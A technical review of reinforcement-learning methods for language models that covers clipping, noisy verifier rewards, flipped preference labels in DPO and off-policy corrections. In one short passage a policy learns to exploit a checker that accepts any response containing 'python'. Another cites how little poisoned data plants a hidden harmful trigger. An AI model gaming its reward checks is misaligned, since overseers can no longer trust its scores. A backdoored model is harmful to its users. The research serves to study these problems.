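The gradient weight is $\rho_t\hat A_t$ inside this range and zero outside it. With $\alpha=3$ and an advantage of −1, ACPO stops lowering a token's probability when its ratio exceeds 3, as dual-clip PPO does with $c=3$. With an advantage of −0.1, it stops only when the ratio exceeds 30. ACPO also has no lower bound on the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5 and an advantage of −1, PPO no longer lowers the probability, while ACPO still applies a weight of magnitude 0.5. ACPO therefore limits extreme updates but, unlike ordinary clipping, doesn't protect negative samples whose probability has already fallen.

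Huang and colleagues prove that the mean squared norm of ACPO's gradient is no larger than that of PPO's, assuming that both rules keep the same share of tokens and that the average squared norm of the gradient of a token's log-probability doesn't depend on the token's ratio or advantage. This result follows almost directly from the fact that ACPO discards the largest weights. It implies lower variance only if the two average gradients also have about the same norm.

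Adding ACPO's clipping to PPO improved accuracy in mathematics by 1.6 to 4.0 points across four Qwen models, and adding it to GRPO improved it by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Each figure compares the checkpoints that scored best on the test benchmarks, so the smaller gains are uncertain. In the GRPO runs, ACPO's limits were 2 for groups of four and 3 for groups of eight. With right-or-wrong rewards, normalised advantages in these groups can't exceed about 1.7 and 2.6 respectively, so ACPO clipped no fresh samples and affected only tokens whose ratios had risen.

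Huang and colleagues attribute the larger gain in PPO to its finer, token-level advantages. But value networks track individual steps poorly, so it is at least as plausible that PPO's advantages contained more extreme errors for ACPO to discard. ACPO leaves false negatives of ordinary size unchanged.

### Experiments that add noise to rewards

Researchers have tested how much noise reinforcement learning can tolerate by deliberately corrupting its rewards. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the average observed reward is

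$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

The baseline removes the constant $\rho^+$, and the factor $J$ shrinks the difference between correct and incorrect responses. With 10% wrong acceptances and 20% wrong rejections, 70% of the difference remains.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how reward errors affect GRPO. If $J$ is positive, the policy still improves, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to favour wrong answers. In runs on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, training switched between improving and worsening the policy at about $J=0$, as predicted. At $J=0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were correct answers rejected, and 14.6% when all were wrong answers accepted.

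This order follows from their formula for the average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect responses, $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. When 15% of responses are correct, the gap is 1.45 with wrong rejections and 0.69 with wrong acceptances. The order reverses once more than half of the responses are correct. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), wrong acceptances also lowered scores more than wrong rejections did. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% wrong rejections and 46.8% with 10% wrong acceptances.

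Errors that affect a whole group alike do less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and flipped test results with 10% probability in four patterns. The table shows the best validation reward, which is close to the share of tests passed.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
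| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all responses to a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all responses | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

When every result for a prompt flips, each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. With flip probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, or 80% of it at $p=0.1$. When only one response's results flip, the error distorts how that response compares with the rest of the group. With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B lost about 2 points at 30% noise and much more at 40%. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

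PPO has shown similar tolerance. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped all rewards for a random share of questions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards and 4.8% before training. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the tolerance may depend on the model. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 use a Qwen model.

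A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct the rewards so that they are right on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r-\rho^+)/J$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate of wrong acceptances and $J$ is 1 minus both error rates. With 10% wrong acceptances and 20% wrong rejections, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so the average is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the rescaling. On six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected runs performed nearly as well as runs with clean rewards.

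Gains with real reward models are smaller. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated a reward model's error rates from a small labelled set and corrected for them when training on APPS. Accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. The main runs lacked ratio clipping, but Gupta and Joshi also report a short test from this work in which adding it improved the noisy baseline by about 6 points. Clipping can therefore reduce the damage from random errors, even though it can't identify them.

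Systematic errors are much more dangerous than random ones because they don't average out. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Models trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than those trained on clean data, and newer algorithms did no better than basic GRPO.

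The policy can also learn to trigger a checker's error. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), training with a reward that checked only the format of answers produced the right format 97% of the time, but raised accuracy only about a third as much as training with an exact checker.

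Wrong preference labels can become this more dangerous kind of error when a reward model is trained on them, because it then repeats the same mistakes on similar responses. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on clean preference pairs and another after randomly flipping 30% of the labels, then ran PPO with each. Response quality, as rated by a separate scoring model, kept improving with the clean reward model but declined later in training with the noisy one, where the policy also moved further from the reference model.

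## Wrong labels in direct preference training

DPO has no advantage when labels are wrong. The label determines the direction of the update, and the margin $m$ determines its weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. A flipped label marks the worse response as the better one, so DPO treats the better response as a negative sample and raises the probability of the worse one, even if the policy would almost never generate it.

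### How flipped pairs gain weight

Suppose two pairs are alike except that one has a flipped label. As the policy learns the true preference, the correct pair's margin rises to $m$ and the flipped pair's falls to $-m$. The correct pair's gradient weight falls toward zero, while the flipped pair's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(m)$, rises toward $\beta$. The pairs whose labels most contradict the policy therefore get the most weight.

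The table shows this for many such pairs with 10% flipped labels and $\beta=0.1$.

| Margin of correct pairs | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 23% |
| 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.095 | 69% |

At a margin of 2.2, nine correct pairs push the margin up as strongly as one flipped pair pushes it down. If the margin rises further, the flipped pairs bring it back down. Since $\sigma(2.2)=0.9$, the policy's preference probability matches the share of correct labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* by training a reward model and a DPO policy on one pair with 20% or 40% of its labels flipped. In both cases, the preference probability settled near the share of correct labels.

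Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as similar pairs have the same margin. But a large network can also fit each pair individually, especially over several passes through the data. A flipped pair's weight then shrinks only after the policy has learned the wrong preference for that prompt.

### Label noise and advantage noise

Noisy advantages in PPO can match the DPO weights at the balance point, apart from the factor $\beta$. Suppose a policy always answers correctly and a checker randomly rejects 10% of its answers. An accurate value network predicts a reward of 0.9, so accepted answers have an advantage of 0.1 and rejected answers have an advantage of −0.9.

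DPO uses the same wrong label at every pass. With PPO, if the checker wrongly rejects an answer and its errors are independent, it will probably accept that answer the next time PPO samples it. A learned reward model is closer to DPO in this respect, because its errors also persist.

### The same labels in a reward model

A reward model trained on flipped labels meets the same problem, since its loss has the same form. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a close equivalence for a linear reward model and a log-linear policy. RLHF and DPO then both reduce to logistic regression on the same noisy labels. With a loss corrected for random flips, the estimation error in both is roughly

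$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+\sqrt{\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of pairs, $\varepsilon$ the rate of random flips, and $\alpha$ the share of labels that an adversary has chosen to corrupt. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The final guarantees for the two families differ only in how much the data must cover, and here RLHF has the advantage. However, that advantage belongs to a pessimistic version of RLHF that assumes the lowest plausible reward, which standard PPO doesn't do.

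A reward model can average out random labeling errors before its scores are used to train the policy. Suppose people prefer accurate answers 90% of the time. If 10% of the labels are flipped, accurate answers win only 82% of the labeled comparisons, and the fitted reward difference falls from 2.2 to 1.5. The reward model still ranks accurate answers higher, and the effect on the optimal policy is the same as raising $\beta$ by 45%. DPO's shared weights can average out errors too, but training on a flipped pair also directly changes the probabilities of its two responses. An error on one training pair affects PPO only if it changes the reward model's scores for responses that the policy samples.

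This averaging has limits. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipping 40% of the labels in a curated dataset lowered a reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark from 83.9% to 60.6%. Combining several reward models adds further averaging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that with 25% label noise, PPO with an ensemble stayed close to its best performance even over 10,000 steps.

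Systematic errors don't average out. If annotators favour long answers regardless of quality, more pairs reinforce the mistake, and PPO can then exploit it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that real errors depend on the example, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Using an automatic tool, they flagged 1.4% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF as possibly mislabelled, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. If 48% of labels were flipped at random, there would be almost nothing to learn, so the tool probably also flags many pairs whose answers are similar in quality.

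Wrong labels may do little harm when the two options are close in quality. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small vision-language model supplied preferences for a simulated pole-balancing task and got 45.8% of them wrong. The agent still learned the task, but it failed completely with random errors at the same rate. The learned reward remained correct in most situations, which suggests the wrong labels fell mainly where they mattered least.

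### Corrections that use a flip rate

Write $\mathcal{L}(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss and $\varepsilon$ for the assumed flip rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO), also called label smoothing, mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the second loss instead:

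$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(m)+\varepsilon\mathcal{L}(-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(m)-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Their gradient weights are

$$\beta\,\big[\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta\,\Big[\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big].$$

Both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong and that the developer knows the rate or can tune it.

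With $\varepsilon=0.1$, cDPO widens a margin up to 2.2 and narrows it above that. This prevents extreme margins, but it doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. When 10% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO already settles at a margin of 2.2, and cDPO at 1.5.

rDPO does undo the effect on average. Across nine correct pairs and one flipped pair with the same underlying margin, its pushes add up to what DPO would produce from clean labels. But rDPO achieves this by pushing harder on every pair, including the flipped ones, whose weight can reach $1.125\beta$. A correct pair's weight never falls below $0.125\beta$. At a margin of 5, rDPO therefore pushes a rejected response down about 20 times as hard as DPO does, and the push on an already unlikely negative never fades out. rDPO also needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, or 1.6 times as many at 10% flips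 and 25 times as many at 40%.

UDPO, from Wang and colleagues, instead fits the probability of seeing the noisy label. Up to a constant, its loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight peaks at $\beta/2$ when the margin is −1.1, then falls toward zero as the policy contradicts the label more strongly. Wang and colleagues prove that setting the flip rate $\varepsilon$ too high does no harm, but they assume that one response is always truly preferred. If people's preferences split 60 to 40, setting $\varepsilon=0.4$ would treat their mild preference as certain.

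### Corrections without a flip rate

IPO needs no estimate of the noise. Its target gap, 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$, also applies to flipped pairs, so they stop affecting training once the gap reaches 5 nats in the wrong direction. If similar pairs share a gap and 10% of them are flipped, the learned gap falls from 5 nats to 4. At this optimum, a flipped pair's gradient on the gap is still nine times as large as a correct pair's, as it is at DPO's optimum.

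Distributionally robust methods optimise for a range of possible data distributions, and their effect on flipped labels depends on the range. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), uses the loss

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\mathcal{L}(m)/\beta'}\big].$$

Dr. DPO multiplies a pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, so pairs with a high loss count for less. This implicitly treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, so correctly labeled pairs that are hard to learn are also discounted.

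*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in prompts, responses and labels together. Its KL-based version trains against a worst case that puts more weight on high-loss pairs. This can help if users' preferences later shift, but it also puts more weight on pairs with flipped labels, which tend to have high loss. *TPO* (2026) includes a form of robustness to changes in the labels alone. It adds a penalty on positive margins, which keeps them bounded. This is close to label smoothing, because $\mathcal{L}(-m)=\mathcal{L}(m)+m$ makes the cDPO loss equal to $\mathcal{L}(m)+\varepsilon m$.

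Other methods estimate how reliable each label is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts the chance of a flip from features such as response length, which works only if those features explain the errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the margin to divide each pair's weight between three possibilities: a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight from 0 to 1 that can fall only when the policy contradicts the label. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 removes its effect and 0 reverses it.

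These methods are limited because a single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, even the best possible detector, knowing the true margin $m$, errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$. At a margin of 1, this probability is 27%.

To defend against deliberate attacks, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the $K$ pairs with the most influence on training. This method assumes that the attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, but doesn't assume that the flips are random.

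### Experiments with flipped labels

In simulations with a linear model, Luo and colleagues found that the effect of wrong labels depended on how the labels were flipped. Random flips mainly made DPO underestimate the strength of preferences. rDPO, which corrects for the flip rate, recovered some of that strength and reduced the relative error from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle between the estimated and true preference directions stayed at 0.38. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle rose to 0.59 for both methods.

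They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with a share of the labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
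| rDPO, true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods performed no worse as the noise increased, but finding the wrong labels can't be the main reason. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. Reliability-weighted DPO detected only about 30% of the flips and also flagged 11–13% of the other pairs. Both methods beat DPO even when no flips were added, so they probably also reduce overfitting.

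DPO doesn't always decline this steeply. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), its win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%.

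### Is DPO less robust than PPO?

Few experiments flip the same labels for both DPO and PPO, though researchers often say that DPO is less robust to noise. Wang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same datasets at the same flip rates, but they tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 20 responses instead of running PPO. They measured win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge.

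| Model and task | Reward model, 0% / 20% / 40% flips | DPO, 0% / 20% / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO lost 17 points on average and the reward models lost 15. The choice of direct loss mattered more, since rDPO and Dr. DPO each lost about 9. Picking the best of 20 responses also stays within about 2 nats of the starting model, so there is much less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes than in a long PPO run.

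Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used both DPO and PPO to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The training data was 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, and they applied each correction either to DPO or to PPO's reward model. The scores are average ratings from the sentiment classifier that defined the true preferences.

| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, no correction | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, robust correction |
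|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Here PPO did worse than DPO, both without a correction and with the robust correction. The ranking isn't reliable, because the task is easy, the model is small, and DPO's score without a correction ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 during training. The result still contradicts any general rule that a reward model protects PPO from wrong labels.

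Label smoothing helped PPO in this experiment and hurt DPO. Wang and colleagues also found that it slightly improved average results for reward models and slightly worsened them for DPO. This is likely because smoothing shrinks reward differences but keeps their order, and picking the best response requires only the order. In DPO, the same shrinkage keeps the policy closer to the reference model. However, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that both cDPO and rDPO slowed DPO's decline on safety data. Results for IPO also conflict. It scored well above DPO on average in Wang and colleagues' tests but below it on the film reviews, at 0.82.

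The common claim that DPO is more vulnerable to wrong labels than reward-model-based methods has better support when the labels are corrupted deliberately. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2024) reports that planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour required poisoning at least 4% of the data for PPO-based methods, but as little as 0.5% for DPO.

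## Policy gradients on stale data

PPO seldom trains on negatives the policy would hardly ever write, because the policy has just generated them itself. That protection depends on fresh samples, and large training runs often use old ones. Generating responses takes a lot of time, so developers do it in bulk, or on separate machines while the policy keeps changing. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) measure staleness as the number of policy updates per batch of responses. Standard GRPO makes about four, so a run of 4,096 updates has to switch between generating and training 1,024 times. When both ran at once on separate GPUs, the training GPUs still spent 24% of their time waiting for samples under standard GRPO, but less than 1% when samples could be up to 1,024 updates old.

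Even new responses can be slightly off-policy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EPIC* that generation and training software use different numerical routines, so the same weights give a token slightly different probabilities in each.

A stale batch, like DPO's dataset, can contain responses that the current policy would almost never write. Suppose the policy wrote a wrong response when its probability was 0.1, and 500 updates later that probability is one in a million. A fresh batch would almost certainly not contain the response, but the stale batch still does. The loss alone now determines how strongly training lowers the response's probability.

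### Why uncorrected negatives have no limit

The simplest policy gradient, REINFORCE, multiplies each response's reward $R$ by the gradient of its log-probability. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, work out what happens when the samples come from an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and nothing corrects for this. With a reward of +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones, the update maximises

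$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The first sum can't exceed zero, but the second term grows without limit as the probability of any wrong response approaches zero. For a wrong response with an old probability of 0.1, lowering the current probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ adds 1.4 to the objective but raises the expected reward by at most two millionths. Raising a correct response from an old probability of 0.1 to 1 adds only 0.23. DPO avoids this problem because its loss can't fall below zero and its push on a rejected response fades, though slowly.

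The exact correction multiplies each response's update by the importance ratio of the whole response, $w=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, which makes each response's average contribution the same as with fresh samples. But $w$ is a product of per-token ratios, so it varies enormously. For a 100-token response, $w$ is about 131 if every token has become 5% more likely and about 0.006 if every token has become 5% less likely.

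Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, therefore treats correct and wrong responses differently.

| Method | Weight of a correct response | Weight of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 1 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance sampling | $w$ | $w$ |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(w,1)$ | $\min(w,1)$ |
| TOPR | 1 | $\min(w,1)$ |

As a wrong response becomes less likely, TOPR's push against it weakens in proportion to the response's probability, much faster than DPO's does. If the response becomes more likely, the push never exceeds its original strength. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded when the weight of a wrong response can fall to zero. Any positive floor on that weight, even 0.01, makes the objective unbounded.

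Correct responses keep a weight of 1 because a weight of $w$ would make recovery very slow for any that had lost most of their probability, perhaps as a side effect of pushing down similar wrong responses.

### PPO, DPO and TOPR on one fixed set of samples

Le Roux and colleagues compared these losses on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, then trained with each method for one pass over these roughly 120,000 samples, without drawing new ones. They used no KL penalty or baseline. For DPO, they paired correct and wrong solutions to the same problem.

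Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions didn't contain the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO, with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, made little progress because the probability ratios of most samples soon left that range. DPO did clearly better than PPO, and TOPR did best.

PPO stayed stable here by learning less. A fixed dataset has no next batch to reset the ratios, so once clipping removes a negative token's gradient, PPO can learn little more from that token. DPO and TOPR can keep lowering the probability of the same wrong response because their weights shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero. The test is far outside PPO's intended use, which is a few updates per batch, but it shows that PPO's clipped loss has no general advantage over DPO's when both learn from the same old samples.

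Dropping the wrong solutions also kept training stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with TOPR. The gain from keeping them came mainly from problems the model had rarely or never solved.

Full importance sampling, which lacks TOPR's truncation, matched TOPR in the default setting, where only about a third of the samples were wrong and gradient clipping masked the gradient's growing size. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of wrong samples to 60% and the clipping threshold a hundredfold. Under these conditions, TOPR still improved the model, but full importance sampling damaged it, leaving 31% of its solutions without a readable answer, compared with 12% before training.

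### Off-policy, a baseline changes the goal

A baseline changes the average update on old samples, but not on fresh ones. For plain REINFORCE, Le Roux and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline $c$ from every reward adds the term $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the loss. A negative baseline therefore pulls the policy toward the one that generated the data, and a positive baseline pushes it away.

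A baseline also changes the balance between correct and wrong responses. With rewards of +1 and −1, correct responses get a weight of $1-c$ and wrong ones a weight of $1+c$. If a share $p$ of the samples is correct, their effective share is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}.$$

The table gives the baseline needed for several effective shares.

| Effective share of correct responses | Baseline if 50% are correct | Baseline if 10% are correct |
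|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.38 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 |

TOPR's accuracy peaked at an effective share of correct samples of about 10–20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, and fell markedly when the share exceeded 50%. On GSM8K, the peak was in about the same place whether 10% or 50% of the samples were actually correct. A low effective share may work better because it gives more weight to hard problems, which produce most of the wrong answers. In an experiment with repeated rounds of sampling, the researchers kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

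Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They study REINFORCE on old samples without importance ratios, and prove that the policy improves when the baseline is below the old policy's average reward. They advise emphasising correct responses. Setting the baseline $c$ to the average reward, $2p-1$, in the formula always gives an effective share of 50%, so their safe region is above 50%, while TOPR's best results are well below 50%.

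The importance ratio can explain the difference. In a policy with a separate logit for each response, the uncorrected update changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\big(R(y)-c\big)-\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(\bar R-c\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the old policy's average reward. With a baseline below $\bar R$, the last term holds back responses that are already likely. With a baseline above $\bar R$, it has the opposite sign and raises each response's logit in proportion to its current probability, whether the response is right or wrong. Any response that gets ahead then tends to pull further ahead, and the policy can collapse onto it.

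TOPR can start on the dangerous side of this boundary and cross to the safe side during training. At an effective share of 20%, wrong responses start with four times the total weight of correct ones. Their weight shrinks with their probability, so correct responses outweigh them once wrong responses average less than a quarter of their old probability. Without the ratio, wrong responses keep their full weight and continue to outweigh correct ones. A low share of correct responses is therefore reasonable only if the loss pushes down less on wrong responses as they become less likely.

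Plain REINFORCE may have collapsed on GSM8K because of the problems that the model failed more than half the time. On those problems, the baseline of zero was above the average reward. The same baseline was used for all problems, and it was well below the overall average because about two-thirds of the samples were correct, which is why the collapse seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues' result.

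### Objectives without importance ratios

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, study losses that don't weight old samples by an importance ratio at all. An existing method of this kind, OAPL, minimises

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\hat A\Big)^2.$$

This resembles IPO, in that the loss gives each response a target and pushes it back if it overshoots. The targets may not be reachable together, because probabilities have to sum to one. Sakhi and colleagues show that the ratio $w^*$ at the solution satisfies

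$$\log w^*+\tau w^*=\frac{\hat A}{\beta},$$

where $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. When $\tau$ is zero, the solution is the same exponential formula as in RLHF, with the old policy as the reference model. A positive $\tau$ makes it more cautious about good responses. For $\hat A/\beta=3$, the exponential formula makes a response 20 times as likely, but with $\tau=1$ the factor is only 2.2. For $\hat A/\beta=-3$, the two solutions are nearly the same. A negative $\tau$ makes the policy more aggressive than the exponential formula and very sensitive to errors in the advantage.

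The baseline determines the sign of $\tau$. OAPL subtracts a baseline of $\beta\log$ of the group's average $e^{r/\beta}$ from each reward $r$. This baseline is never below the group's mean reward $\bar r$, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that with finite groups it puts the policy on the unstable side. They propose $\hat A=r-\bar r+\beta$ instead, which sets the baseline slightly below the mean, as Arnal and colleagues advise.

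The change matters a good deal for negatives. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. OAPL's baseline is then 0.93, and its target makes a wrong response 11,000 times less likely. With the proposed baseline of 0.4, the solution makes the same response about 57 times less likely. The correct responses become about twice as likely in both cases, so the larger fall adds almost nothing to their probability.

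Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with samples 32 updates old, at $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Their version stayed stable at all three, while OAPL lost entropy and accuracy when $\beta$ was small. It also reached higher accuracy than OAPL with samples 128 and 256 updates old. However, these runs used OAPL's formula with a single $\beta$. In practice, OAPL computes the advantage with a separate, much larger $\beta$, which moves its baseline close to the mean. The experiments therefore support the analysis of the baseline, but they don't show that the new method beats OAPL as people use it.

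### The tokens after an abandoned prefix

TOPR weights a whole response by one ratio, while PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token. Tian and colleagues found a failure caused by these per-token ratios when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, making 1,024 updates on each batch. With the usual clipping range, accuracy levelled off early because more and more tokens lost their gradient. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned much faster but then collapsed.

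Before the collapse, the average ratio of tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply. Tian and colleagues flagged any such token whose ratio fell below 0.0001 and tested which updates caused the collapse. Removing the flagged tokens did not prevent it, but removing the tokens that came after the first flagged one did.

A token's ratio doesn't measure how likely the policy is to reach that point in the response. Suppose the third token of a wrong response has a ratio of 0.00001, and each later token has a ratio of 1. The third token gets almost no push, but the later ones get the full push in a context that the current policy reaches 100,000 times less often than the old one did. These later tokens are out-of-distribution negatives, even though their individual ratios are 1. DPO has the same problem with the later tokens of a rejected response.

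The *EPIC* paper derives the exact correction for a token as the product of all ratios up to and including its own. Its method clips based on the geometric mean of those ratios. When Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was trained on old samples, the method beat GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response, by 6.5 percentage points. Developers have not settled on one approach. The paper lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as trained with token-level clipping, and Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld as trained with GSPO.

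μ-GRPO, a method from Tian and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. It clips ratios only outside the range 0 to 5 and discards an entire wrong response while any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.0001. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the number of updates per batch in brackets.

| Model | GRPO (4) | GRPO (1,024) | μ-GRPO (1,024) | Training hours, GRPO (4) and μ-GRPO |
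|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 and 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 and 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 and 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 and 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 and 51.3 |

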